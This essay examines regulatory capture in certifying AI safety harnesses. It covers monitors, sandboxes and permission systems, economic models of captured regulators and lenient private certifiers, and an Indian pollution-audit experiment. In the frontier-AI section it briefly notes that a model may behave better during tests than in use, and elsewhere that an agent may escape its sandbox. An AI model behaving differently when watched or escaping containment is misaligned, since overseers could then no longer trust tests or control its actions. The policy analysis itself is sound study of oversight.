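# Regulatory Capture in the Certification of AI Safety Systems

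## What a safety harness is, who might approve it, and what capture means

Regulatory capture is industry influence on policymakers that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. Scholars have looked for it in the regulation of railways, broadcasting, airlines, medicines and banks, often in agencies whose approval a company needs before it can sell anything. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. AI companies surround their models with software and procedures that limit, monitor or stop what the models do, and a number of proposals would have a government agency or a government-licensed private body certify that these protections work. Good certification could spare the public a lot of harm, but a captured certifier could approve weak protections, keep out the established companies' rivals, or do both.

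### The parts of a safety harness

A language model on its own only produces output, such as text. It can send an email or pay a bill only when other software gives it information, carries out the actions it proposes and keeps track of what has happened. Engineers call this software the agent harness, and the model and harness together an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) splits the harness into eight components, some of which, such as planning and memory, exist mainly to get work done. The safety harness is the part that limits, watches or stops the model, along with the related human procedures.

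Suppose a company gives an agent the job of handling supplier invoices. The agent reads a shared mailbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order, prepares payments and answers suppliers' questions. Its safety harness might have these parts:

- An input filter screens each email and attachment before the model receives it, and holds back anything suspicious for a person to look at.
- An output filter screens what the model produces. It would block a reply that contained another supplier's bank details.
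- A monitor follows the agent's behaviour over time. It may be a simple program, a second AI model or a member of staff, and it can catch patterns that no single message would reveal, such as thirty changed account numbers in one afternoon.
- A sandbox fences off the agent's computing environment. The agent can reach the invoice folder and the accounting system, but not the payroll or the open internet.
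- A permission system sorts the actions available inside that fence. The agent may match invoices freely, needs a clerk's approval to pay more than $1,000, and may never delete accounting records.
- A log records messages, actions and approvals, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.
- A shutdown control lets a person halt the agent, cancel its passwords and freeze payments in progress.

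Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox from the permission system because they fail independently. An agent that never leaves its sandbox can still wipe the invoice folder if the permissions are too loose, and strict permissions don't stop a program that has already escaped the sandbox. If a certificate covered a single "security layer", the buyer couldn't tell which of these failures the certifier had ruled out.

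*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that safety cannot rest on the model or on written instructions alone, and that the harness must be able to overrule the model and wait for a human decision. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) distinguishes a guardrail, which is a constraint in software, from an oversight policy, which specifies where a human must step in. Oversight policies are harder to certify because they depend on people. A certifier can test a guardrail by running the software, but to test an oversight policy it has to watch the people making the decisions, since a clerk who approves 400 payments an hour may not be reading any of them.

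*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) represents the full agent harness as H = (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ). A is the set of acting components, T the tools they can call and R the resources they can access. The permission policy Π fixes which agents may use which tools and resources, the information-flow policy Φ limits what agents may share with one another, and the coordination protocol Σ covers delegation, confirmation and the checking of results. Given a goal G and a starting environment D₀, the harness produces a trajectory τ (the observable sequence of steps) and a final output y. A certifier needs to examine both τ and y, because a test that scored only y would pass the invoice agent even if it opened unrelated confidential contracts before paying the right sum.

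*HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of 128 test workflows, supports this worry with its finding that high task performance can mask unsafe execution. Good records of τ are also not yet the norm. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects and found that moderate isolation was common but high-assurance auditing was rare.

### Three things an agency might approve

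Under approval regulation, a company may sell or use a product only after the product has undergone required tests and the government has approved it. For AI safety measures, the government could approve the harness as a product, a developer's whole safety programme, or the private body that checks either one.

Approving the harness as a product is the most concrete option, and it would let a small company buy protection that someone has already tested. But *HarnessRisk* compared 14 pairings of model and harness and found that the models' safety rankings could change substantially from one harness to another. Because safety depends on the pairing, a certificate would have to name the models it covers. It would also go out of date quickly. Gertler and colleagues point out that harnesses change between releases, between runs and, where agents edit their own tools and settings, during a run.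 They want developers to record what ships, what may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any material changes during it, and the state at the end. Without records of this kind, an agency could be certifying a configuration that no longer exists.

Approving a safety programme means judging how the company tests its models, who can overrule a warning and what happens after an incident. This avoids the pairing problem, because the programme covers both the model and the harness. But it relies on examiners' discretion, since there is no set standard for a good safety culture, and they would spend much of their time on documents that the company wrote.

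The third option requires less work from the state because the agency licenses private certifiers and leaves the inspections to them. These certifiers are called independent verification organizations (IVOs) in US proposals. If each developer chooses and pays its own certifier (the client-pays arrangement), the agency has to worry about the certifiers' relationships with developers as well as its own dealings with industry.

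As of December 2026, governments do versions of this in neighbouring fields, and China's rules for cybersecurity products are a close parallel. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于调整网络安全专用产品安全管理有关事项的公告* (2023), an announcement issued jointly with four other bodies, allows products in an official catalogue to go on sale only after a qualified organisation has certified or tested them against mandatory national standards. The government also publishes a list of these organisations, so both the products and their checkers need approval. The rules would cover an AI safety harness only if the catalogue listed that kind of product.

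The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved over 800 medical devices containing AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval regulation for the most advanced models. Cloud services that hold US federal data must pass a certification process called FedRAMP. In 2024, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, described such requirements as haphazard because they cover a few uses of AI but not the sector at large.

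The duties that Gertler and colleagues found in enacted law for developers' programmes are mostly to document and report. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, and California's SB 53 has transparency and reporting provisions. None of the laws they examined prescribes a common record of the harness, and a duty to file a document does not require a developer to wait for permission.

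Private testing has begun as well. Knowles (2026) reported in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that the testing firm NSS Labs had published a framework for validating AI guardrails with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell AI security products. That support might improve the tests or make them more lenient. We need a stricter definition of capture than "industry was involved" to tell these possibilities apart.

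### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influencing policymakers through particular mechanisms.

Neither industry influence nor harm to the public is enough on its own to count as capture. Suppose an agency approves a monitor for invoice agents, and the monitor misses most fraud because the agency's test cases were out of date. The public is worse off, but no company pressed for those test cases, so this is an honest error that better test cases would fix. Now suppose harness makers lobby the agency for a common log format, the agency adopts it, and auditors find their work easier. Industry got what it wanted, and nobody was harmed. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because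 companies know things about their systems that regulators do not.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses a stricter definition, under which the industry must have deliberately turned regulation away from the public interest, either consistently or repeatedly. Someone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry, and show that deliberate industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

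Many accusations of capture fail on the last of these. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a commission would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one interested party predicted. Similarly, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927 suited existing stations, and later writers credited it to their quiet influence. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a study found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers had also wanted the band left as it was.

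For AI, saying what the public interest is may be the harder task. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, who named 14 different goals for regulation. Someone who prioritizes innovation and someone who prioritizes preventing harm can disagree about whether anything went wrong in the same approval.

Elected politicians also pressure agencies, sometimes to industry's advantage. Moss and Carpenter cite the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling, where some of the pro-industry pressure came from voters and from legislators who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. At the mine safety agency, political appointees measurably affected regulators' actions, beyond the influence of industry. A president who campaigns on faster AI approvals, wins, and orders the agency to speed up is exercising political control, which the next election can undo. The same order is capture if AI companies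 procured it and the public suffers for it, since the definition covers influence on legislatures and the White House as well as on agencies. The agency would behave the same way in either case, so observers cannot distinguish political control from capture by watching the agency alone.

### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms of capture. The most familiar is advocacy, in which companies lobby officials, meet them privately and testify at hearings. Companies can also use procedural obstruction, delaying a decision with lawsuits, requests for reconsideration or stalling in committee. They can reward officials or their campaigns with donations, gifts and bribes, or privately threaten officials with litigation or damage to their reputations. Through the revolving door, staff move between the regulator and the industry, so an examiner may be judging a future employer.

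In information capture, companies influence what the regulator knows and which questions it asks. Through agenda-setting, they get the regulator to adopt the industry's view of which risks matter. Through information management, they withhold facts, release them selectively or falsify them. Through information overload, they send the agency more submissions than its staff can process.

In cultural capture, officials favor certain people without any bargain. They lean toward people they see as their own kind (group identity), people they know (relationship networks), and people they look up to (status). In AI, the people they look up to are often the engineers who build the models.

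Industry can also exert influence through third parties. It can shape the research that regulators rely on (academic capture) or what journalists write (media capture), and it can run public relations campaigns in the hope that policymakers will follow public opinion. It can also influence the auditors and standards bodies that do part of a regulator's job (private regulator capture). A certifier paid by the companies whose systems it certifies is an obvious candidate for this.

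Scholars disagree about how much of this counts as capture. Wei and colleagues count cultural capture even when industry only takes advantage of existing social ties. Carpenter and Moss count it only if firms deliberately try to shape opinion for private benefit, so their definition excludes an official who has always admired AI engineers and whom no company has courted. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is much broader, listing 27 mechanisms that include companies' violations and contentious interpretations of existing law. It catalogs tactics and does not try to measure how much capture has occurred. Carpenter and Moss's definition will miss some real cases, but it is safer for judging a particular agency because it gives the accused something to rebut.

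### Too strict for entrants, too lax for incumbents

Capture can make rules tighter or looser. In entry-barrier capture, established companies (incumbents) obtain rules that newcomers struggle to meet. The economist George Stigler made this version famous in 1971. A harness regulator might demand two years of operating logs, which no start-up could have, before it considers an application, or it might model its standard tests on the largest developer's existing design.

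Carpenter and Moss call the opposite case corrosive capture, in which companies get the rules or their enforcement weakened. The harness regulator might accept a developer's test results without checking them, or let an old approval cover a harness that has since changed. Both kinds of capture can occur together. A certificate that costs $5 million in paperwork but involves hardly any testing would keep small firms out while requiring little of large ones.

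Wei and colleagues note that most people who say "regulatory capture" in AI policy mean the kind that creates barriers to entry, although most of their interviewees worried more about weak rules or none. Moss and Carpenter think pressure to reduce regulation is now probably the much more common form across industries. Pressure can also come from outside the regulated industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to lawyers and to health care, education and media companies, whose economic interests AI threatens and who might press a central regulator to hold it back. Carpenter and Moss's definition can cover such groups, since they use "industry" partly as shorthand for any special interest.

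### Weak and strong capture

How much capture matters depends on what the public would have without the regulation. Capture is weak, on Carpenter and Moss's definition, if it reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. An agency in that condition is semi-captured. Capture is strong if the public would do better with no regulation, or with a wholly new regime. Some invented values show the difference:

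| Regime | Net value to the public | Effect of abolishing it | Effect of removing the capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – |
| Honest | 100 | −100 | – |
| Weakly captured | 40 | −40 | +60 |
| Strongly captured | −30 | +30 | +130 |

Moss and Carpenter express the same idea using a regulation's benefits B, its costs K, and the loss from capture C. If the threshold for a worthwhile policy is zero, capture is strong when B − K − C is below zero. In the table, B − K is 100, so capture is weak if the loss is 60 and strong if it is 130.

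When capture is weak, reform is better than abolition, because abolition would lose the 40 that remains. Even leaving the agency as it is would be better than closing it, and a reform that recovered a third of the loss would raise the value to 60. When capture is strong, a reform that recovered 20 of the lost 130 would still leave the regime at −10, while abolition would return the public to zero at once. Complete reform would be better than abolition, so the case for abolition depends on capture being so persistent that reform will not reduce it, which Carpenter and Moss assume for the purposes of their definition. Where capture is corrosive, they prefer to replace the whole framework, because removing the rules could give companies what they wanted.

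Even a lax certifier could score below zero, because a certificate changes what people do. The company with the invoice agent might drop its clerk's approval step because an agency had declared the harness safe. A bad certificate would then leave the company more exposed than no certificate.

The strength of capture also depends on how much the regime would be worth without it, not just on the amount of influence. If an honest regime were worth only 20, a capture loss of 30 would make it strongly captured, even though the regime in the table lost twice as much and was still worth 40. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but their evidence comes mostly from long-established American agencies. Whether an AI certifier would fare as well depends partly on how much good its certificates would do without industry pressure. Two people who agree about the industry's hold over such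 an agency can disagree about whether to reform it or close it, because they value an honest version of it differently.

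## Economic models of how an approving agency comes to favour incumbents

Economists have built several models of how an agency that exists to protect the public comes to favour the companies it oversees. In some, companies provide votes, money or jobs in return for favourable treatment. In others, established companies gain an advantage even though nobody does anything improper. Rules against bribery and lobbying would help in the first case but do almost nothing in the second.

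### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He argued that a cash subsidy is a poor choice for an industry seeking help from the state, because it attracts new companies that take a share of it. A rule that keeps new companies out avoids this problem. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

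Voters put up with rules that favour incumbents because a few companies collect the gains while everyone else shares the cost. Suppose a licensing rule for safety harnesses lets four established makers raise their prices by a total of $200 million a year, and two million businesses buy harnesses. Each maker gains $50 million a year and could sensibly spend much of it on lobbyists and campaign contributions. Each buyer loses $100 a year, too little to justify spending an afternoon reading the rule. A legislator who opposes the rule can therefore expect strong opposition from the makers and little support from the buyers.

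The argument is weaker where the customers are few enough to organize. Stigler found that US states with many livestock farmers licensed veterinarians later, presumably because the farmers would have paid the higher fees. Banks and hospitals that buy AI harnesses might resist in the same way. His statistics on licensing were otherwise rather weak, as he admitted, and more than half of his coefficients across 11 occupations were not statistically significant.

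Stigler did not think that industries get everything they want, or that the largest company gets the most, because politics gives small companies more weight than the market does. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest received 3.8%. An AI certifier that served the industry might therefore benefit smaller developers that already held approvals more than the largest developer.

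In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman included voters in the model again. An official who needs support from both producers and consumers will keep granting favours to an industry only until the next favour would lose as much support among consumers as it wins from producers. The four harness makers might want their $200 million but get $120 million, because buyers would start to notice anything more. They might get less after a well-publicized harness failure.

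*George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) collects essays on this literature, including one in which Peltzman describes a case where the balance shifted. In 1971 he sat on a government committee that wanted more competition in trucking and railways. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the shippers who stood to gain barely lobbied. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that the plan had to be dropped, and it was. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years all of it was law. The truckers' position had not changed, but inflation had made falling freight prices politically valuable, and Congress was by then covering billions of dollars of railway losses.

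### Approval costs and prescribed designs

An approval process can favour incumbents simply by being expensive. Suppose getting a harness approved costs $20 million in testing, paperwork and staff time, whatever the applicant's size. That is 0.4% of a year's revenue for a company earning $5 billion, and 40% for a company earning $50 million. The large company may complain about the expense and still benefit. If the requirement deters rivals that would have taken $100 million of its sales, at a 30% profit margin, the company keeps $30 million in profit and is $10 million better off after paying for approval.

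Approval delays also favour incumbents. Carpenter (2004) points out in *Protection without Capture* that a delay to one product may cripple a start-up with nothing else to sell, while an established company can usually absorb it. Carpenter also quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who said that large firms stopped asking for changes to US workplace rules on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out.

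Adequate testing may simply cost $20 million, so this is not yet evidence of capture. Companies also fight rules that later protect them. In the Lancieri and colleagues collection, Carpenter notes that the drug makers with most to gain from the US approval laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both "tooth and nail". To determine whether capture occurred, an investigator would have to go through the $20 million item by item, asking which tests catch dangerous flaws and who asked for the others.

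A rule can also exclude rivals by prescribing a design instead of a result. A design standard might require every harness to contain a second language model that reads each of the agent's messages before it goes out. A performance standard might require the harness to stop at least 95% of the unauthorized payments in a hidden set of test cases and wrongly hold up no more than 1% of the legitimate ones. Instead of using a second model, a start-up's harness might give the agent single-use payment credentials, each valid for one supplier and one amount. If it stopped 99% of the unauthorized payments without holding up legitimate ones, it would meet the performance standard but fail the design standard. To sell it under the design standard, the start-up would have to add a component it doesn't need, perhaps bought from the incumbent whose design the agency copied.

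Stigler's best evidence concerns a technical rule of this sort. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the railways had an interest in low limits. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations, which competed with the trains, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, which did not. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where the railways mostly carried freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucks. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail haul. But limits were also higher in states with better roads, as they would be if states only wanted to protect their highways. The limits reflected both interests, which nobody could have separated by reading the rule.

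An agency that distrusts its own performance tests has a legitimate reason to set a design standard instead. An examiner can confirm by inspection that a component is present, whereas a performance test is only as good as its cases, and a developer who learns the cases can build a product to pass them. However, an incumbent whose design would become the standard has a reason to encourage the agency's distrust of its tests.

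### The price of an examiner's silence

Stigler explained why an industry would want favours but said less about the relationship between a company and the officials who examine it. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled that relationship. The working-paper version, Laffont and Tirole (1988), has three parties: a company, an agency and Congress. The company knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds out, and Congress depends on the agency's report. If Congress doesn't learn that the company has low costs, it pays the company too much. The agency can hide a finding but cannot fabricate one, so withholding findings is the only service it can sell to the company.

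The condition for an honest report needs four quantities:

- *s*₁ is the agency's income if it reports what it found.
- *s*₀ is its income if it claims to have found nothing.
- Φ is what the company gains if the agency keeps quiet.
- λ is the extra cost of a hidden payment. To give the agency a benefit worth $1, the company must spend 1 + λ dollars, because a bribe risks prosecution and a favour is usually worth less to the official than it costs the company.

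By keeping quiet the agency gives up *s*₁ − *s*₀. To make up that loss the company would have to spend (1 + λ)(*s*₁ − *s*₀), and it will not spend more than Φ. The agency therefore reports honestly if

(1 + λ)(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ≥ Φ,

or, dividing both sides by 1 + λ, if

*s*₁ − *s*₀ ≥ Φ / (1 + λ).

Laffont and Tirole were writing about a utility's costs, but their condition also applies to a harness. Suppose examiners discover that a monitor misses a common kind of fraud, and that an honest report would cost its maker $30 million in redesign and lost sales. If λ is 2, the company must spend $3 for each $1 of benefit to the agency, so the reward for reporting has to be at least $10 million. If tighter limits on jobs for former examiners raised λ to 5, a reward of $5 million would be enough. The agency could also reduce the value of silence to the maker. If it could approve the monitor for use only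 on small payments until the maker repaired it, silence might be worth $12 million instead of $30 million, and with λ at 2 the necessary reward would fall to $4 million.

No government pays its examiners $10 million for a finding, though an agency's budget and standing also count as rewards. In practice the other two quantities matter more. In the model, Congress responds by lowering the stakes. It gives companies contracts that come closer to reimbursing their costs, so that a low-cost company gains less by passing for a high-cost one. Companies then have less reason to cut costs, and prices end up higher. Because Congress sets the terms so that collusion is never profitable, companies pay no bribes. The public can therefore lose a lot even when there is no bribery, because the rules that prevent it are clumsier.

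Pressure on an agency from opposing sides can add up instead of cancelling out. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a polluting company and its neighbours, who both want Congress to stay ill-informed, the company because it is then overpaid and the neighbours because Congress then orders less production. Both therefore have a reason to pay for the agency's silence. This depends on the company being too important for Congress to shut down. Still, an AI certifier that hears from both developers and their opponents will not necessarily reach a sensible middle position.

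The model has a single established company and no newcomers, so it can explain why an agency is lenient towards that company but not why it excludes others. It also assumes that evidence cannot be faked, although in practice a large reward for reporting flaws would tempt examiners to invent them. Finally, it assumes that the agency's budget alone sets its chance of discovering anything. With AI, much of the difficulty is in finding the flaw, and that depends on how hard the examiners try.

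### An honest agency that favours familiar companies

Carpenter's 2004 model leaves out the bargain. No company has political influence, and none makes better products than another. The agency reviews new drugs, though the model is meant to cover licences and permits as well, and it cares about its reputation for protecting the public. It revises its estimate of a drug's danger as trial results come in, and must decide when to approve it. Approval is hard to take back, because a recall would show everyone that the agency had made a mistake. But patients without a treatment press for a quick decision, so the agency also has a reason not to delay.

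The agency does best to approve once its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold. That threshold equals the benefit of approval minus the value of waiting for more information. Waiting is worth most when the agency knows least, and this is where a familiar company gains. If *V* is the agency's uncertainty at the start (the variance of its estimate), *t* is the length of the review and σ² is the amount of noise in the tests, the uncertainty that remains is

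*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*V* + *t*/σ²).

Part of *V* concerns the product and part concerns the company that made it. Suppose the product's part is 1 for every company. In Carpenter's set-up, the company's part is also 1 for a newcomer, but it drops to 1/10 for a company with nine approved products. So *V* is 2 for the newcomer and 1.1 for the familiar company. Suppose also that σ² is 4, with time measured in months, and, as a simplification, that the agency approves good products as soon as *S* falls to 0.5. The newcomer then waits 6 months and the familiar company about 4.4. This gap can arise even if their test results are identical, without the agency doing either company a favour.

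An agency may approve a familiar company's products sooner than an unknown company's, even if the familiar company has a slightly bad record, because it knows fairly precisely how risky those products are. Carpenter shows that this holds only up to a point, beyond which the bad record outweighs the familiarity.

Companies that enter a market first have a separate advantage, because political pressure for approval comes mostly from people who have no product. Suppose 1,000 hospitals want a harness for their AI agents and can't get one. If the first product suits 60% of them, approving it satisfies 600. An equally good second product satisfies 60% of the remaining 400, which is 240, and a third satisfies 96. The agency has less reason to hurry each time, and the biggest drop comes between the first product and the second. A later product may wait longer even if it is somewhat better. Large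 companies tend to enter new markets early, so they have this advantage more often.

Carpenter meant his model to challenge Stigler's rule that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. US drug reviews are faster for large and experienced companies, but we would expect that under either capture or Carpenter's model. Under the definitions in the previous section, an agency that behaves like Carpenter's isn't captured, because no company has influenced it. The two explanations can also both be true, and in the model a company with political clout gets an even bigger advantage from entering early.

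It is also unclear how much weight an agency should give to its familiarity with an AI developer. In Carpenter's model, an agency can learn from a company's past products because the company's tendency to make dangerous ones stays the same. A developer's record with output filters may not predict much about the safety of its first sandbox, especially if the underlying model has changed and half the engineers have left. An agency that gave the developer credit for that record anyway would be making a mistake that looked like favouritism to outsiders.

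### Later failures as a test

Products' safety records after approval can help distinguish the two accounts. If the agency approved an incumbent's products quickly because it already knew the company well, they should be about as safe as the newcomers' products that it examined for longer. If it was favouring the incumbent, the incumbent's products should fail more often. The comparison must use failure rates rather than totals because incumbents have more customers. For example, a harness that missed 50 frauds in 10 million payments did better than one that missed 10 in 1 million.

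An honest agency can also produce a gap. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) modelled, without any capture, a company that knows more about its product than the agency does and decides how much to test it before applying. When testing is short, the bad products that the agency approves are more likely to come from larger companies, which can run experiments more cheaply, and the good products it rejects come mostly from smaller ones. The pattern reverses when testing is long. Carpenter's earlier model has a similar implication, since the agency has less to learn by waiting when it knows the company and so accepts a slightly higher estimated danger. A small excess of failures among incumbents after brief reviews is therefore weak evidence of capture, while a large excess after long reviews would be much harder to explain without it.

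Watching how the agency responds to product failures would also help. An agency that learns will raise its estimate of a company's danger after each failure, so the company's next product will start its review at a disadvantage. If an incumbent's harnesses keep failing and its reviews stay as short as ever, learning no longer plausibly explains the short reviews. To make this checkable, an agency would have to publish its review times and keep decent incident records.

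### Certifiers who compete for clients

When companies choose among private certifiers, they can look for a lenient one. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled this for credit ratings in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, a rating agency forms an imperfect opinion of an investment and offers the seller a rating, which the seller pays for only if it uses it. The seller can approach several agencies and buy only the favourable ratings. Some investors take ratings at face value. An agency caught inflating a rating loses future business.

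The agency inflates a rating when the fee is worth more than the reputation it expects to lose. If the fee is $500,000 and inflating carries a 10% chance of an exposure that would cost the agency $4 million, the expected loss is $400,000, so the agency gains by inflating. Bolton and colleagues found that inflation is more likely in booms and when a larger share of investors is trusting. They also found that competition between agencies can make matters worse, since a seller with more agencies to choose from has more chances to get the rating it wants.

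Shopping among certifiers does harm even when every certifier is honest. Suppose each of three AI certifiers mistakenly passes 20% of unsafe harnesses, and their mistakes are independent. A developer with an unsafe harness has a 20% chance of a pass if it can approach only one certifier. If it can try all three without disclosing the failures, its chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

The ratings model takes the penalty for lost reputation as given. Its investors lose their own money when a rating is wrong, so the warier ones have a reason to check more than the rating. A bad harness can hurt people who never saw its certificate and had no say in buying it, so careful buyers would provide less protection than they do in finance.

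*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how a government should pay private certifiers of AI companies in a regulatory market, where the government licenses the certifiers and every AI company has to use one. Each certifier chooses whether to be careful or lax. Being careful costs 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while being lax costs nothing and catches none. The companies see this choice before they make their own. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when they face a careful certifier. Unsafe companies develop faster and are more likely to win the market, but they risk disaster.

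The government can pay a bounty, *g*, for catching unsafe companies. Alternatively it can pay *g* to every certifier and take the money back if the certifier misses an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With *g* at 1.2, the value they mostly use, their formulas give certifiers these profits:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, lax |
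|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if watched | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When certifiers are paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a careful certifier deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses the money it spent on being careful. Certifiers then learn to be lax, and companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful certifier keeps its payment because nothing went wrong, while a lax one has to give its payment back. The payment only has to exceed the cost of being careful.

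Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 certifiers and 50 companies that copy peers who are doing well. Bounties barely changed anyone's behaviour. Vigilant incentives led many but not all certifiers to be careful, and the table shows why. A careful certifier loses money when companies are always unsafe, because it still misses too many of them, and earns less than a lax one when companies are always safe. A bigger payment would make more certifiers careful, but some of them would then be policing products that carry little risk. Raising the detection rate has a similar drawback. In their main case a rate of about 60% worked best, because much higher rates slowed companies down even where society would have preferred speed.

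For the purposes of capture, the model's most important omission is that companies don't choose a certifier for its leniency, because the simulation matches them with one. The model also assumes that the government always finds out when a certifier has missed something. If the government discovers only a fraction *q* of the misses, a lax certifier expects to keep (1 − *q*)*g* of the payment *g*, and being careful is more profitable only if *g* is greater than 1/*q*. With a quarter of the misses discovered, the payment has to exceed 4 instead of 1. If leniency also attracts extra clients worth 0.5, it has to exceed 6. Vigilant incentives therefore need a government that can find failures without the certifiers' help, and Bova and colleagues say that governments would have to keep a strong monitoring capacity.

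### Where drug-style approval fits frontier AI

All these economic models assume there is a product to approve and some way to measure its danger. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether that holds for the most advanced AI models. They argue that drug approval works because a molecule is a definite thing that stays the same after approval, and because the regulator knows which companies are developing drugs and can see that trials are taking place. Researchers also know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have large samples for estimating how often it happens.

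Advanced AI models meet few of these conditions. Retraining a model slightly or putting it inside different software can change its risks, so it is unclear when a modified model needs its own approval. The company that deploys a model is often not the company that built it, and may know much less about it. Unlike a failed drug left in storage, an unapproved model can still cause harm, because a thief can copy and use it.

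Carpenter and Ezell think testing is among the most serious problems. Developers and regulators rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but red teams mostly look for failures that someone has already imagined. Supervisors' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same defect, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

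Enforcement is the other main obstacle, and even the FDA struggles with it. Five years after it approved its new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to conduct follow-up studies. Bank supervision comes closer to the scrutiny AI would need, but US agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners to do it.

Like models, safety harnesses change constantly, but they often have narrower jobs, which avoids some of these problems. For an invoice agent, an examiner can define failure as a payment that nobody authorized and count such payments over thousands of trials. This is much closer to drug testing than judging whether a general-purpose model might one day help cause a catastrophe. If approval regulation works anywhere in AI, harnesses for well-defined jobs seem a good place to start.

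Carpenter and Ezell don't regard the obstacles as permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to detect an unreported project. The expense may also leave few enough developers for a regulator to watch. Having so few would make approval easier to run, but probably also make capture easier. Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can invest in a campaign for favourable laws.

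Carpenter and Ezell also expect regulators to learn. The first US federal drug law, in 1906, gave the government no veto over new medicines. Congress added a veto in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as the science of clinical trials developed. An agency could likewise use lighter rules for AI, such as incident reporting, to learn what to measure before it has to approve anything. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that some harms may be too severe to learn from.

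The rarity of disasters also limits the test for capture. If an agency has approved 40 harnesses, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, we should expect one disaster every 25 years. The agency could be twice as lenient with incumbents as it should be, and the accident record would not show it for decades. Outsiders would therefore have to judge the agency by how it reached its decisions.

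## Experiments that changed how auditors are chosen and paid

Economic models of private certification predict that a company free to choose and pay its own certifier will tend to find a lenient one. Four economists tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They changed how auditors were chosen and paid for about half of a group of factories, left it unchanged for the rest, and had independent technicians measure the pollution again.

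### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to send a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure air and water pollutants. The court tried to keep auditors honest by requiring teams to have technical degrees and a fresh certificate every two years, and by barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

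These safeguards achieved little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and gave them only a cursory review.

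The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, a random 233 of them came under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
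- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

A 20% chance of a re-check threatened audit firms more than the figure suggests, because a firm in the new system had about nine plants in the first year. If each plant had a 20% chance, the firm had only a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of having none of its plants re-checked.

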